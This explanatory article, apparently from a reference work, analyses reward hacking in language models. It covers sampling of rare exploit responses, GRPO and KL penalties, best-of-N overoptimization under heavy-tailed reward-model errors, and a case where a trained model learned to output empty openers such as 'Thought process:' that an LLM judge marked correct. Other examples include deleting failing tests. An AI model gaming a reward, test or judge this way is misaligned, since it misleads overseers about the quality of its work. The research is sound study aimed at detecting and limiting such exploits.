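# Reward hacking and rare responses: how sampling and training at scale find the flaws in a proxy objective

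## Proxy rewards, sampling and rare responses

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores well on the measure used to train or select it without doing what its designers wanted. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program attempts a task many times, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Researchers have collected examples since at least the 1980s, mostly from games and simulated robots. Reward hacking is now a practical problem for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because developers train them with reinforcement learning on millions of responses.

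Training of this kind can only reward responses the model has produced. So an exploit, a kind of response that earns reward through a flaw in the score, has to turn up by chance before it can spread. According to one explanation of reward hacking, many exploits start out as responses the model almost never gives, often because they open with a word the model ranks low. They still appear if enough samples are drawn, and rewarding them makes them common.

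### The score and the goal

The *true objective* is what the designers want from a response. They can rarely measure it, because having people carefully judge millions of answers is too expensive and some qualities have no agreed test. So they use a *proxy reward*, a measurable score that stands in for the true objective. The score may come from a reward model (a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer), from a judge (a language model prompted to grade responses), or from running a program's tests.

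The standard example is a boat race, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). People who play the video game CoastRunners understand the goal as finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Their agent instead ended up circling in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored about 20 percent more on average than human players.

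Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point in 1975 about monetary policy, where a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking for language models in terms of r*(x, y), the true value of response y to prompt x, and r̃(x, y), the proxy reward. The proxy is misspecified if it ranks some responses in the wrong order. Reward hacking occurs when optimization moves probability towards responses with high r̃ while r* falls. Wang and colleagues think the proxy reward and the true value agree among ordinary responses but diverge among kinds of response that were scarce in the evaluator's training data. If so, there is some reason to look for flaws among rare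 responses. But an exploit that was scarce in the evaluator's training data may be common in the model's output, and one that the model rarely produces may have been common in that data.

In one formal sense, nearly all proxies are flawed. Joar Skalse and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022), call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that when every possible random policy is allowed, a pair of reward functions can meet this condition only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward gives no guidance. For nearly any useful proxy, then, some policy does better on the proxy than another but worse on the task. The theorem does not show whether training will ever reach such a policy.

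The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that when it trained a model against a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. In response, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that stage, and did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks.

### One token at a time

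A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process for the next one. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, called a *policy*.

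Temperature controls how often a model samples unlikely tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) gives the formula: at temperature t, the probability of a token with raw score u is proportional to exp(u/t). A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, a lower one favours the most likely tokens, and a higher one brings the probabilities closer together. If there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 99 percent and 1 percent, the unlikely one drops to about 0.01 percent at temperature 0.5 and rises to about 9 percent at temperature 2. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone and sampled at temperature 1, so unlikely tokens came up as often as the model's probabilities implied.

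Improbable tokens are sampled more often than one might expect. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, wrote incoherent text when they sampled from its full distribution. They blamed an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together have too much probability. If the tail holds 1 percent of the probability at each position, a passage of 200 tokens has an 87 percent chance of containing at least one token from it. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, removes the tail before each draw, which also prevents any exploit that begins with a removed token.

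Since each draw depends on the tokens before it, the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(response) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so any particular page of text is extremely improbable, even an ordinary one. A "rare response" therefore has to mean a rare *kind* of response. The probability of a kind is the sum of the probabilities of all the wordings that belong to it, so an exploit with a thousand possible phrasings may be fairly common even though each phrasing is rare.

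### Two ways to be rare

A response with a probability of about 1 in 10,000 might contain a single token with a probability of 0.0001, after which the rest is almost certain. For example, a coding model might hardly ever write the word that commits it to deleting a failing test, but almost always delete the test once it has written that word. The response might instead contain ten tokens with a probability of 0.4 each, with the rest almost certain, since 0.4^10 is about 0.000105.

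The totals are nearly the same, but the responses are built differently. A token with probability 0.4 may well be the model's top choice at that point, with the other 0.6 spread over many alternatives. If that holds at all ten points, the response is rare even though it contains no low-ranked token.

Temperature also affects the two cases differently. If every uncertain point has just two options, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the probability of the single-token route by a factor of about 10,000, and that of the ten-token route (0.4 against 0.6 each time) by a factor of about 14. If instead each token at 0.4 is the most likely of many options, lowering the temperature makes the response more likely.

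Training must also change the model differently in each case, either by a very large amount at one token or by a modest amount at each of ten. The forum post *Does reward hacking work via large rare behavior changes* raises the question of whether models that learn to strip the assertions out of failing tests differ from the original model slightly at every token or enormously at a few. The rare-response explanation applies most literally if they differ enormously at a few. An exploit made up of ten unremarkable choices would still be rare at first, and sampling would still have to find it, but the explanation based on low-ranked opening tokens would be wrong for that exploit.

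### Unlikely and bad are different things

A low-probability token is often a mistake that random sampling lets through, but it need not be sub-optimal. Its probability measures how often the model chooses it, not how well it serves the task.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* that some unlikely tokens in mathematical reasoning are useful and others are noise. Words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps" were useful even when improbable, because they could start a new line of reasoning. Words such as "cost" and "fine" were noise. Rewarding randomness indiscriminately amplified the noise too, and performance collapsed sooner than under ordinary training. Discarding the least likely tokens and protecting the rest worked better, because the useful low-probability words were on average more likely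 than the useless ones. With this method, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-14B-Base averaged 60.17 percent on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.66 points better than with earlier methods.

A rare but useful token can become common during training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero almost never used "wait" to signal reflection early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it much more often after step 8,000. Although nobody regards this as reward hacking, it fits the rare-response explanation of exploits, in which a seldom-used token helps to earn reward and training draws many samples.

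Responses can also be likely but bad. When Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 search for the most probable text instead of sampling, it repeated the same sentence over and over. Flattery and padding may likewise be common in a model's answers before it is trained on any reward, and training can find an exploit that is already common without drawing a rare sample.

A token that opens an exploit is sub-optimal for the true objective, but it may be the best available token for the proxy reward, which is the only reward used in training.

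### Rare events in many samples

Suppose a behaviour appears in a fraction p of responses, and draws are independent. The chance that one draw misses it is 1 − p, the chance that n draws all miss it is (1 − p)^n, and so the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a behaviour appears in one response in 100,000 (p = 0.00001), the chance of seeing it at least once is about 1 percent in a thousand samples and 99.995 percent in a million, where it occurs about ten times on average. A developer who reads a thousand responses before training will almost certainly miss it, but it will almost certainly occur during a training run that samples a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about models in public use, which answer billions of queries a day after being tested on hundreds or thousands.

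Real training runs sample enough responses for rare behaviours to matter. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps and sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions at every step, for a total of about 5.3 million responses. A behaviour that stayed at a rate of one in 100,000 responses throughout would have appeared about 53 times.

The formula assumes a fixed rate, but training changes the rate as it goes. The rate also differs from prompt to prompt, which an average can hide. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that on any single problem the chance of repeated failure falls exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Averaged over many problems, success can improve far more slowly, because a few problems with tiny success rates remain unsolved even after many attempts. The same applies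 to exploits. If one prompt in a thousand elicits an exploit 1 percent of the time and the others never do, the average rate is again one in 100,000. But sampling one randomly chosen prompt a thousand times gives only a 0.1 percent chance of seeing the exploit, where the formula gives 1 percent. Finding it requires sampling many prompts as well as many responses.

### What one training step does

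A sampled exploit becomes common only if something selects for it. The simplest selection method is best-of-N, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, without any training. How badly this can go depends on the proxy's error tail, meaning how quickly very large scoring errors become rare. Training selects for high proxy reward too, but it does so by changing the model.

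*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, called rollouts, and the proxy reward scores each one. To calculate a rollout's *advantage*, the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from the rollout's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes the tokens in rollouts with positive advantage more probable and the tokens in rollouts with negative advantage less probable. Every token in a rollout usually gets the same advantage, whether it helped or not.

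Because rollouts are compared only within their group, an exploit's advantage depends on how the other rollouts score. In a group of 16 rollouts that each score 1 or 0, if one exploit passes and 15 honest attempts fail, the exploit has an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure about −0.26. If 14 honest attempts pass alongside the exploit and one fails, the exploit and each honest success get only 0.26. If all 16 pass, there is no learning signal, as *F-GRPO* (2026) points out for any group with identical rewards. A rare exploit is thus reinforced most strongly on prompts where the model seldom succeeds honestly. Over thousands of steps, this reinforcement can be enough to raise a behaviour's frequency from near zero, as the AI company Prime Intellect found in its own experiments.

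Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward to limit how far training moves the policy from the original one. The penalty is a coefficient β times the KL divergence, which measures that distance in units called nats. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy that maximizes a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes β as setting how heavily movement away from the original policy is penalized.

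An exploit can earn enough extra reward to outweigh the penalty. In theory, the best policy under a penalty with coefficient β multiplies each response's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the total to one. Suppose an exploit has an original probability of 0.0001 and earns one point more than every other response. With β = 1, its probability rises only to about 0.00027, but with β = 0.1 it rises to about 69 percent. Real training works from samples and does not compute this optimum, so an exploit that is never sampled is not directly reinforced, however high its reward. In practice, the penalty is often weak. DeepSeek used a coefficient of 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the reference moved with the policy. The experiments in *F-GRPO* set the penalty to zero.

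### The claim in four links

The rare-response explanation can now be stated as a chain:

1. The proxy reward has flaws, so that some responses score well without achieving the true objective.
2. Sampling reaches those responses, even if the model seldom gives them at first.
3. Selection or training favours them once they appear.
4. The model's capability changes how much each of the other three matters.

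Any link in the chain can fail. Responses that exploit a flaw may be too rare for any feasible number of samples to include one. An exploit may appear regularly but gain no advantage, because honest answers score just as well. Or the exploit may have been common from the start, in which case the search for rare responses explains very little. Each of the later cases tests at least one of the chain's four links, but few test all of them.

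The effect of capability is the hardest to predict because there are good arguments in both directions. Wang and colleagues expect exploitation to get worse as models improve, since a stronger policy searches harder and can act on its evaluator as well as on the task. But a stronger model also solves more problems legitimately, and GRPO gives an exploit little advantage in a group where most attempts already pass. Which effect is larger may depend on whether developers keep giving the model harder tasks as it improves.

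## Picking the best of many samples with a reward model

Best-of-N is the simplest setting for testing the rare-response explanation because the model doesn't change. Any exploit that reaches the user was already among the model's samples, and only selection can have made it more common.

Suppose an exploit appears in 0.1 percent of a model's responses, and the reward model always scores those responses above all others. Best-of-N returns the exploit whenever at least one of the N samples contains it. By the rare-event formula given earlier, that happens 0.4 percent of the time at N = 4, 6.2 percent at N = 64 and 63 percent at N = 1,000.

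This happens only if the exploit scores at the very top. If 1 percent of responses are honest answers that outscore the exploit, best-of-N returns the exploit at most 3.5 percent of the time, at around N = 95. By N = 1,000 it almost never does, because the samples nearly always include one of those honest answers.

### The top of the score distribution

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express the value of best-of-N as a single integral:

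V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N u^(N−1) du

Here u is the rank of a response's proxy score among all the responses the model might give to that prompt, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Q(u) is the average true value of responses at rank u, and V(N) is the average true value of the response that best-of-N returns. The factor N u^(N−1) is the weight that selection puts on each rank. All N samples rank below u with probability u^N, and the weight is the derivative of that probability with respect to u.

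At N = 1 the weight is the same everywhere, so V(1) is the model's average. At N = 64, 47 percent of the weight lies in the top 1 percent of scores, and at N = 1,000 practically all of it does. The formula uses only ranks, so any change to the reward model's scores that preserves their order leaves V(N) the same.

Suppose a reward model ranks responses perfectly except for the top 0.1 percent, which are exploits worth nothing. Every other response has a true value equal to its rank, on a scale from 0 to 1. A random response is then worth 0.50 on average. The average value of the response chosen by best-of-N rises to a peak of 0.94 at N = 31, then falls to 0.92 at N = 64 and 0.37 at N = 1,000, which is worse than choosing at random.

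A developer who tested this reward model only at small N would have seen nothing wrong. Gui and colleagues prove that if two versions of Q differ only in the top fraction d of scores, the resulting values of V(N) differ by at most 1 − (1 − d)^N times the range of true values. This bound is never more than N × d times that range. With d = 0.001, the flaw can lower V(N) by at most 1 percent of the range at N = 10, and it stays hard to detect until N is about 1/d, or 1,000.

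The usual tests of reward models are no better at finding such a flaw. They mostly measure how often the model prefers the better of two responses, and only about one random pair in 500 includes a response from the top 0.1 percent. A developer also can't extrapolate from a rising curve, because Gui and colleagues show that for any curve measured up to some N, another curve matches it as closely as one likes over that range and later falls back to the average.

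They also show that V(N) can fall only if Q falls somewhere. An extra sample changes the result only when it scores higher than the current best, and it then adds the difference in Q between the two ranks. A dip in Q may not make V(N) fall, because heavy sampling can smooth it over. To explain a fall in V(N), we therefore need to explain why the highest-scoring responses would be worse than those just below them.

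### How the error tail decides the outcome

The simplest model of a flawed score is S = R + ε, where S is the proxy score, R is the true value and ε is a random error that does not depend on R. True values are bounded, so much of a sufficiently high score must be error. Whether such a score is still evidence about R depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows.

Suppose half of all responses are correct (R = 1) and half are wrong (R = 0). A correct response scores 5 if its error is 4, and a wrong one scores 5 if its error is 5. The odds that a response scoring 5 is correct are therefore the probability density of an error of 4 divided by that of an error of 5. The table gives the chance that such a response is correct for three error distributions, each with a scale of one.

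| Error distribution | Score 3 | Score 5 | Score 20 | Best-of-N as N grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 92% | 99% | over 99.99% | keeps improving |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% | levels off |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 68% | 55% | peaks, then returns to 50% |

To get the same score as a right response, a wrong one needs an extra point of error. If errors are Gaussian, that extra point makes the error less likely by a factor that grows with the score. If they follow a Laplace distribution, the factor is always e. If they follow a Student's t distribution, which has heavy tails, an error of 20 is almost as likely as one of 19, so a score of 20 is only weak evidence that the response is good.

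Gui and colleagues prove these limits in general. They also calculate that, in the heavy-tailed case with half the responses correct, best-of-N peaks at 5 samples for one degree of freedom, 11 for three and 22 to 24 for five. Even in the Gaussian case, the error rate shrinks more slowly than any power of N.

In simulations with up to 512 samples, the errors with the heaviest tails (2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom) produced a decline at every correlation tested between proxy and truth, from 0.5 to 0.95. A better-correlated proxy made the decline later and milder but did not prevent it. With 30 degrees of freedom, the curve was still rising at 512 samples, although the theory implies that it must eventually turn. It must also turn when nearly all errors are Gaussian but a tiny fraction come from a heavy-tailed source, because that source eventually supplies all the extreme scores and best-of-N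 drifts back to the average.

If the reward model's error is independent of a response's true quality, best-of-N is never worse on average than a random draw, however heavy the error's tail. With a heavy enough tail, it becomes no better than a random draw as N grows.

### When bad responses have the largest errors

Exploits are by definition bad responses that the reward model overrates. The size of the error therefore depends on the response's true value, so the result is very different from the one for independent errors.

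Suppose again that half of all responses are correct. Correct responses have normally distributed scores with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Wrong responses also have normally distributed scores, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The reward model ranks a correct response above a wrong one more often than not, but the probability that a response is correct falls from 67 percent at a score of 2 to 45 percent at 3 and 1.5 percent at 5. The highest scores belong almost entirely to wrong responses because their scores vary more.

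Gui and colleagues prove that when a reward model's errors are Gaussian and their spread depends on the true value, best-of-N converges, as N grows, on responses at whichever level of true value has the widest spread. If that level is below average, picking the best of enough samples gives worse results than picking at random. This happens because the spread affects the log-probability of an extreme score s at order s², while the true value affects it only at order s. In one of their simulated failures, the reward model still ranked 82.8 percent of pairs correctly.

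This case resembles reward hacking much more closely than independent noise does. It also doesn't require extreme errors, since it is enough for the reward model to be slightly more erratic on bad responses than on good ones.

### Why a KL penalty fails against heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty is not guaranteed to limit the effect of a reward model's errors during training if those errors are heavy-tailed, which they define as the chance of exceeding t shrinking more slowly than every exponential e^(−at).

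Their proof constructs a policy directly. Take all the responses whose reward exceeds some high threshold t, raise their total probability to c/t, and scale down everything else to make room. Each of those responses earns at least t, so the average reward rises by roughly c or more. The KL cost is about

(c/t) × log[(c/t) / original probability].

As the threshold t rises, the gain in average reward stays at c or above, but the change in KL divergence depends on the tail of the reward distribution. With c = 1 and a heavy tail, where the chance of exceeding t is t^(−3), the KL divergence is 0.013 nats at a threshold of 1,000 and about 0.00003 nats at a million. With a light tail, where the chance is e^(−t), it is about 1 nat at both thresholds.

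With heavy tails, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model. Such a policy responds as the original model would nearly all the time, so its true value hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for unlimited proxy reward with no more true value than before training. By contrast, they prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit.

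The same arithmetic gives the price of a single exploit. Suppose a model produces a certain string with probability 0.000001, and training raises that to 1 percent. The KL divergence is

0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 × log(0.99 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats.

That is a ten-thousandfold increase for a very small KL divergence. For comparison, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the KL divergence of best-of-N as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.19 nats for choosing the better of two samples. With the KL coefficient of 0.001 that DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the reward gained from the ten-thousandfold increase would offset the KL penalty if the string earned just 0.008 points more than an average response.

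Making a model produce strings that nobody would sample takes a far larger KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues ran an adversarial search against Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, repeatedly swapping tokens to raise the reward. The best string they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model Llama 2. A policy that produced that string 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama 2, as much as best-of-N with 1.7 million samples, and its average reward would be only about 0.02 higher.

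The difference comes from how the improbability is spread across tokens. Over the 133 tokens used in the search, the adversarial string averages one chance in 24,000 per token, so the model ranks nearly every token low. A string with a probability of one in a million might contain just one such token. A KL penalty works well against gibberish like the adversarial string but poorly against an exploit that is one unlikely word away from ordinary text, which is the kind that sampling can actually reach.

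The theorem proves that certain policies exist, but it doesn't prove that training will find them. In the power-law example with a threshold of 1,000, the original probability of exceeding the threshold is one in a billion. A run of 5.3 million samples, like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, would have about a 0.5 percent chance of drawing at least one such response. Kwa and colleagues also note that the outcome depends on training dynamics, and that their low-divergence policies are only one of many families that score well.

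### Evidence from real reward models

The best-known measurements of the rise and fall date from 2022 and used models of the GPT-3 generation. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then selected responses with the small models and measured the true value of those responses with the large one.

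As N grew, the true value rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the curve followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α sets the initial gain and β the eventual loss, so that the peak comes at d = α/2β. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it successfully on a run up to N = 60,000. The coefficient β shrank steadily as the proxy reward model grew, which they interpret as greater robustness. The size of the model writing the responses made little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimized about as much as one with 1.2 billion, although they compared only those two sizes.

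A KL penalty did not help much either. In the reinforcement-learning runs, it had about the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the true value reached at a given KL divergence.

Independent Gaussian noise alone cannot explain these curves, because the true value would then have kept rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to selecting responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length well after it stops helping.

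Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy-tailed errors. They used the Starling reward model to score 16,000 responses sampled from Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were roughly normal, with light tails. A smaller reward model based on Pythia 1.4B gave a similar result on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify.

This evidence is limited because Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the reward and inferred the tails of the error from them. A sample of 16,000 also provides almost no information about flaws rarer than one in 16,000. And light tails guarantee good results only if error and true value are independent. In the example above where wrong responses have a wider spread, selection fails even though every distribution is Gaussian. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence probably explains the decline that Gao and colleagues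 saw, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones.

Gui and colleagues examined the highest-ranked responses on tasks where a program can check the answer. Their main data set has 32 responses per prompt from each of four models, on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction-following and Python programming. Thirteen trained reward models scored the responses, giving 65 combinations of reward model and benchmark. For each combination, they compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring responses with the average accuracy for the same prompt.

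The top four were worse than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations, all in programming. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy was highest at two samples and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at 32. With three others, accuracy was lower with two or more samples than with one. Between N = 1 and N = 32, it fell by 7.6 points with Nemotron-340B, 16.5 with Starling-7B and 17.1 with InternLM2-7B. Nemotron-340B is by far the largest of these reward models, so size alone did not prevent the decline.

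The Starling 7B model on this list is surprising, because Kwa and colleagues had measured light tails in one. In the wider data, too, the spread of a reward model's highest scores did not by itself predict where limiting N would help. Comparing scores with correct answers predicted this very well, but so did ordinary ranking accuracy, and the data were not enough to separate the two. In theory, an accuracy test can miss a flaw confined to the very top of the ranking, but most failures in this data set came from reward models that were poor at judging code in general.

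A second experiment used larger pools of 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 1,819 mathematics problems. None of the four reward models tested produced a clear decline in performance when given both question and answer. When given only the answers, one of them, Tulu-3 8B, did produce a decline. Performance on the harder problem set peaked at N = 4 and fell 6 points by N = 256. The decline largely disappeared when Gui and colleagues kept the usual chat format and replaced the question with a fixed placeholder, so the unfamiliar input format may have contributed more to the decline than the missing question.

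So failures at the top of the ranking look rare, at least outside programming. But a pool of 32 or 256 responses reveals little about exploits much rarer than 1 in 32 or 1 in 256, respectively. The opening example's exploit, which appears in 1 in 1,000 responses, could be present in all of these combinations and hardly affect the results.

### Selecting less aggressively

The obvious remedy is to stop sampling before the decline begins. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. They propose hedging, which means using the proxy score but not trusting it fully.

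One way to hedge is soft best-of-N, which picks one of the N samples at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 every sample is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. Another is a new method called best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of samples and returns the best. It has one parameter, and its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average proxy reward. An algorithm called HedgeTune finds the setting at which the true value stops rising.

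In a test with 60,000 responses to a single prompt, Khalaf and colleagues deliberately made the proxy wrong for the top 5 percent of scores. With about 50 or more samples, well-tuned soft best-of-N achieved about 10 percent more true value than ordinary best-of-N. They also trained small proxy reward models on the preferences of a larger one. When those proxies led to reward hacking, tuning again kept the true value near its peak. The best setting for a proxy that was wrong throughout was not to select among responses at all.

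This kind of hedging has much the same effect as drawing fewer samples. Suppose soft best-of-N uses ranks as scores, with λ = 10 and a very large pool. It returns the 0.1 percent exploit about 1 percent of the time, and its average response is at the 90th percentile. Plain best-of-10 returns the exploit about as often, with an average at the 91st percentile. In practice, Gui and colleagues found that capping N and soft selection each recovered 9.2 points of accuracy in the six programming failures.

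HedgeTune's main assumption is that the developer can obtain true scores for a one-time calibration, perhaps from an expensive judge. The calibration needs several thousand scored responses to detect an exploit that occurs once in a thousand.

HedgeTune also relies on the average true value having only one turning point as N grows. Khalaf and colleagues' theorem that this average turns at most once for any bounded true reward is too strong as stated. Suppose responses are worthless up to the 90th percentile of scores, perfect from there to the 99.9th, worthless again from there to the top millionth, and perfect within the top millionth. The integral for V(N) then gives 0.10 at N = 1, 0.95 at N = 50, 0.01 at N = 10,000 and almost 1 at N = 10 million, so the average turns twice. The theorem's conclusion holds if Q turns at most once, which is the condition Gui and colleagues impose. A reward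 model with several unrelated flaws at different score percentiles may not satisfy that condition.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how good any selection method could be. Their answer depends on *coverage*, which measures how much more often a good policy would give its responses than the existing model does. If the ideal response has a probability of 1 percent, the coverage coefficient C is 100, and the developer needs on the order of 100 samples to find it. They prove that best-of-N falls short of the good policy by at most about

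R × C × log(R/ε) / N + √(N × ε²),

where R is the maximum reward and ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the model's ordinary responses. The part with C falls as N grows, because good responses become easier to find. The part with √N grows, because overrated responses do too. On some problems, they show, the loss really is that large.

The average error can be very small while this happens. Suppose the reward model is perfect except that it overrates one exploit, which appears in 0.1 percent of responses, by one point. Then ε² is only 0.001, but √(N × ε²) is about 0.25 at N = 64 and 1 at N = 1,000, which is the full range of a reward between 0 and 1.

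Huang and colleagues propose a pessimistic method that multiplies each response's original probability by

max(0, (proxy reward − λ) / β),

where β sets the degree of caution and λ makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the best policy under a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which punishes large increases in probability much more severely than KL divergence does. In the earlier example, a KL penalty with β = 0.1 let an exploit rise from 0.01 percent to 69 percent. The pessimistic policy with the same β raises it only about elevenfold, to 0.11 percent, and drawing more samples does not change that.

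The guarantee assumes that rewards are bounded and that the average squared error is a fair measure of the reward model. The best β depends on the coverage and the error, which developers usually don't know, so in practice they have to tune β.

In tests with Microsoft's small model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 samples per question, the benefit of the pessimistic method depended on the reward model. With a weak reward model on grade-school mathematics, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent relative to the unassisted model, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9 percent. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1 percent and the pessimistic method by 12.4 percent, so even thousands of samples did no visible harm and left little for the pessimistic method to correct. Huang and colleagues report that many of the differences across their tasks were not statistically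 significant.

A pessimistic selection rule can produce more unsafe responses than plain best-of-N. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) ran responses to harmful prompts through a safety filter and then selected among those that passed. With one reward model, the share of unsafe responses rose from 9.1 percent at N = 1 to 13.4 percent at N = 256. With another, which ranked the safe responses higher, the share fell to 6.8 percent on the same candidates. A pessimistic rule gave up some of the benefit of that ranking, and the share was 8.7 percent.

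## A judge that rewards the word "Solution"

Unlike best-of-N, training can make an exploit more common in the model's own output. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the model stopped answering questions and wrote only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge marked most of these empty responses correct.

### The collapsed run

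The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Alibaba with 72 billion parameters. It received a question, a response and a reference answer, so it did not have to solve the question itself. It had to output YES if the response's final answer matched the reference and NO if it didn't. The response earned a reward of 1 for a YES and 0 for a NO. Developers use a language model for this comparison because a simple program often fails to recognize the same answer written in a different form.

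Zhao and colleagues use a school arithmetic problem as an example. Ali has $21, Leila gives him half of her $100, and the question is how much he has now. The reference answer is 71. The response "Solution" contains no number to compare with 71, so a judge should output NO, but strong judges can output YES.

The model in training was Qwen2.5-7B, which had learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. It wrote four responses to each of 30,000 questions, for a total of 120,000 rollouts. Training used REINFORCE, an older algorithm related to GRPO.

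Early in training, the average response length dropped sharply to under 30 tokens and stayed there, while the KL divergence from the original model surged. A normal run followed a very different course. When Zhao and colleagues gave the collapsed model 5,000 new questions, 94.26 percent of its responses were just "Thought Process:" and another 3 percent were "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge rated about 90 percent of the responses correct. Zhao and colleagues name "Solution" among the phrases the model had fallen into, but "Solution" on its own is not among the thirteen openers that account for 99 percent of these final responses.

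### Which token was rare

"Solution" and "Thought process:" are ordinary ways to begin an answer, but it is unusual to stop there. A language model ends a response by producing a special end token, which it presumably ranks very low after an opener like these because the working normally follows. If so, the exploit needed only one improbable choice of token.

This is an inference, because Zhao and colleagues do not report the probability of the end token at that point or how often the original model gave empty answers. The initial rate of empty answers may not have been very low, since a model without instruction training can stop at erratic points.

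The timing of the collapse gives a rough lower limit on the combined initial rate of all the empty openers. If the collapse began within the first third of the run, or about 40,000 rollouts, a kind of response with an initial rate of one in a million would have had only a 4 percent chance of appearing by then, whereas one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would have appeared about four times. The combined rate was therefore probably well above one in a million. The KL penalty was also too small to prevent the collapse. At the run's coefficient of 0.01, always giving a response that started at 1 in 10,000 reduces the reward by about 0.09 points, while a YES earns a full point.

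The model could also have reached the empty opener by small steps, without ever sampling anything very rare, if the judge accepted slightly incomplete solutions first and then shorter and shorter ones. The sharp drop in length makes a sudden discovery more likely, but a curve of averages can't rule out a quick series of steps.

Sampling may also have determined which opener the model settled on. In later tests on questions from many subjects, the same judge accepted "Solution" 69.2 percent of the time, the Chinese word for it 68.0 percent and "Thought process:" 67.0 percent. These rates are similar, at least on those questions, yet the model settled almost entirely on "Thought Process:", plausibly because the original model was already more likely to write that phrase and stop.

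### Ten empty answers

To test how general the flaw was, Zhao and colleagues submitted ten strings with no content as answers to about 18,000 questions from five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution" and its equivalents in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The standard prompt required judges to output NO if a solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous, so every YES was a false positive.

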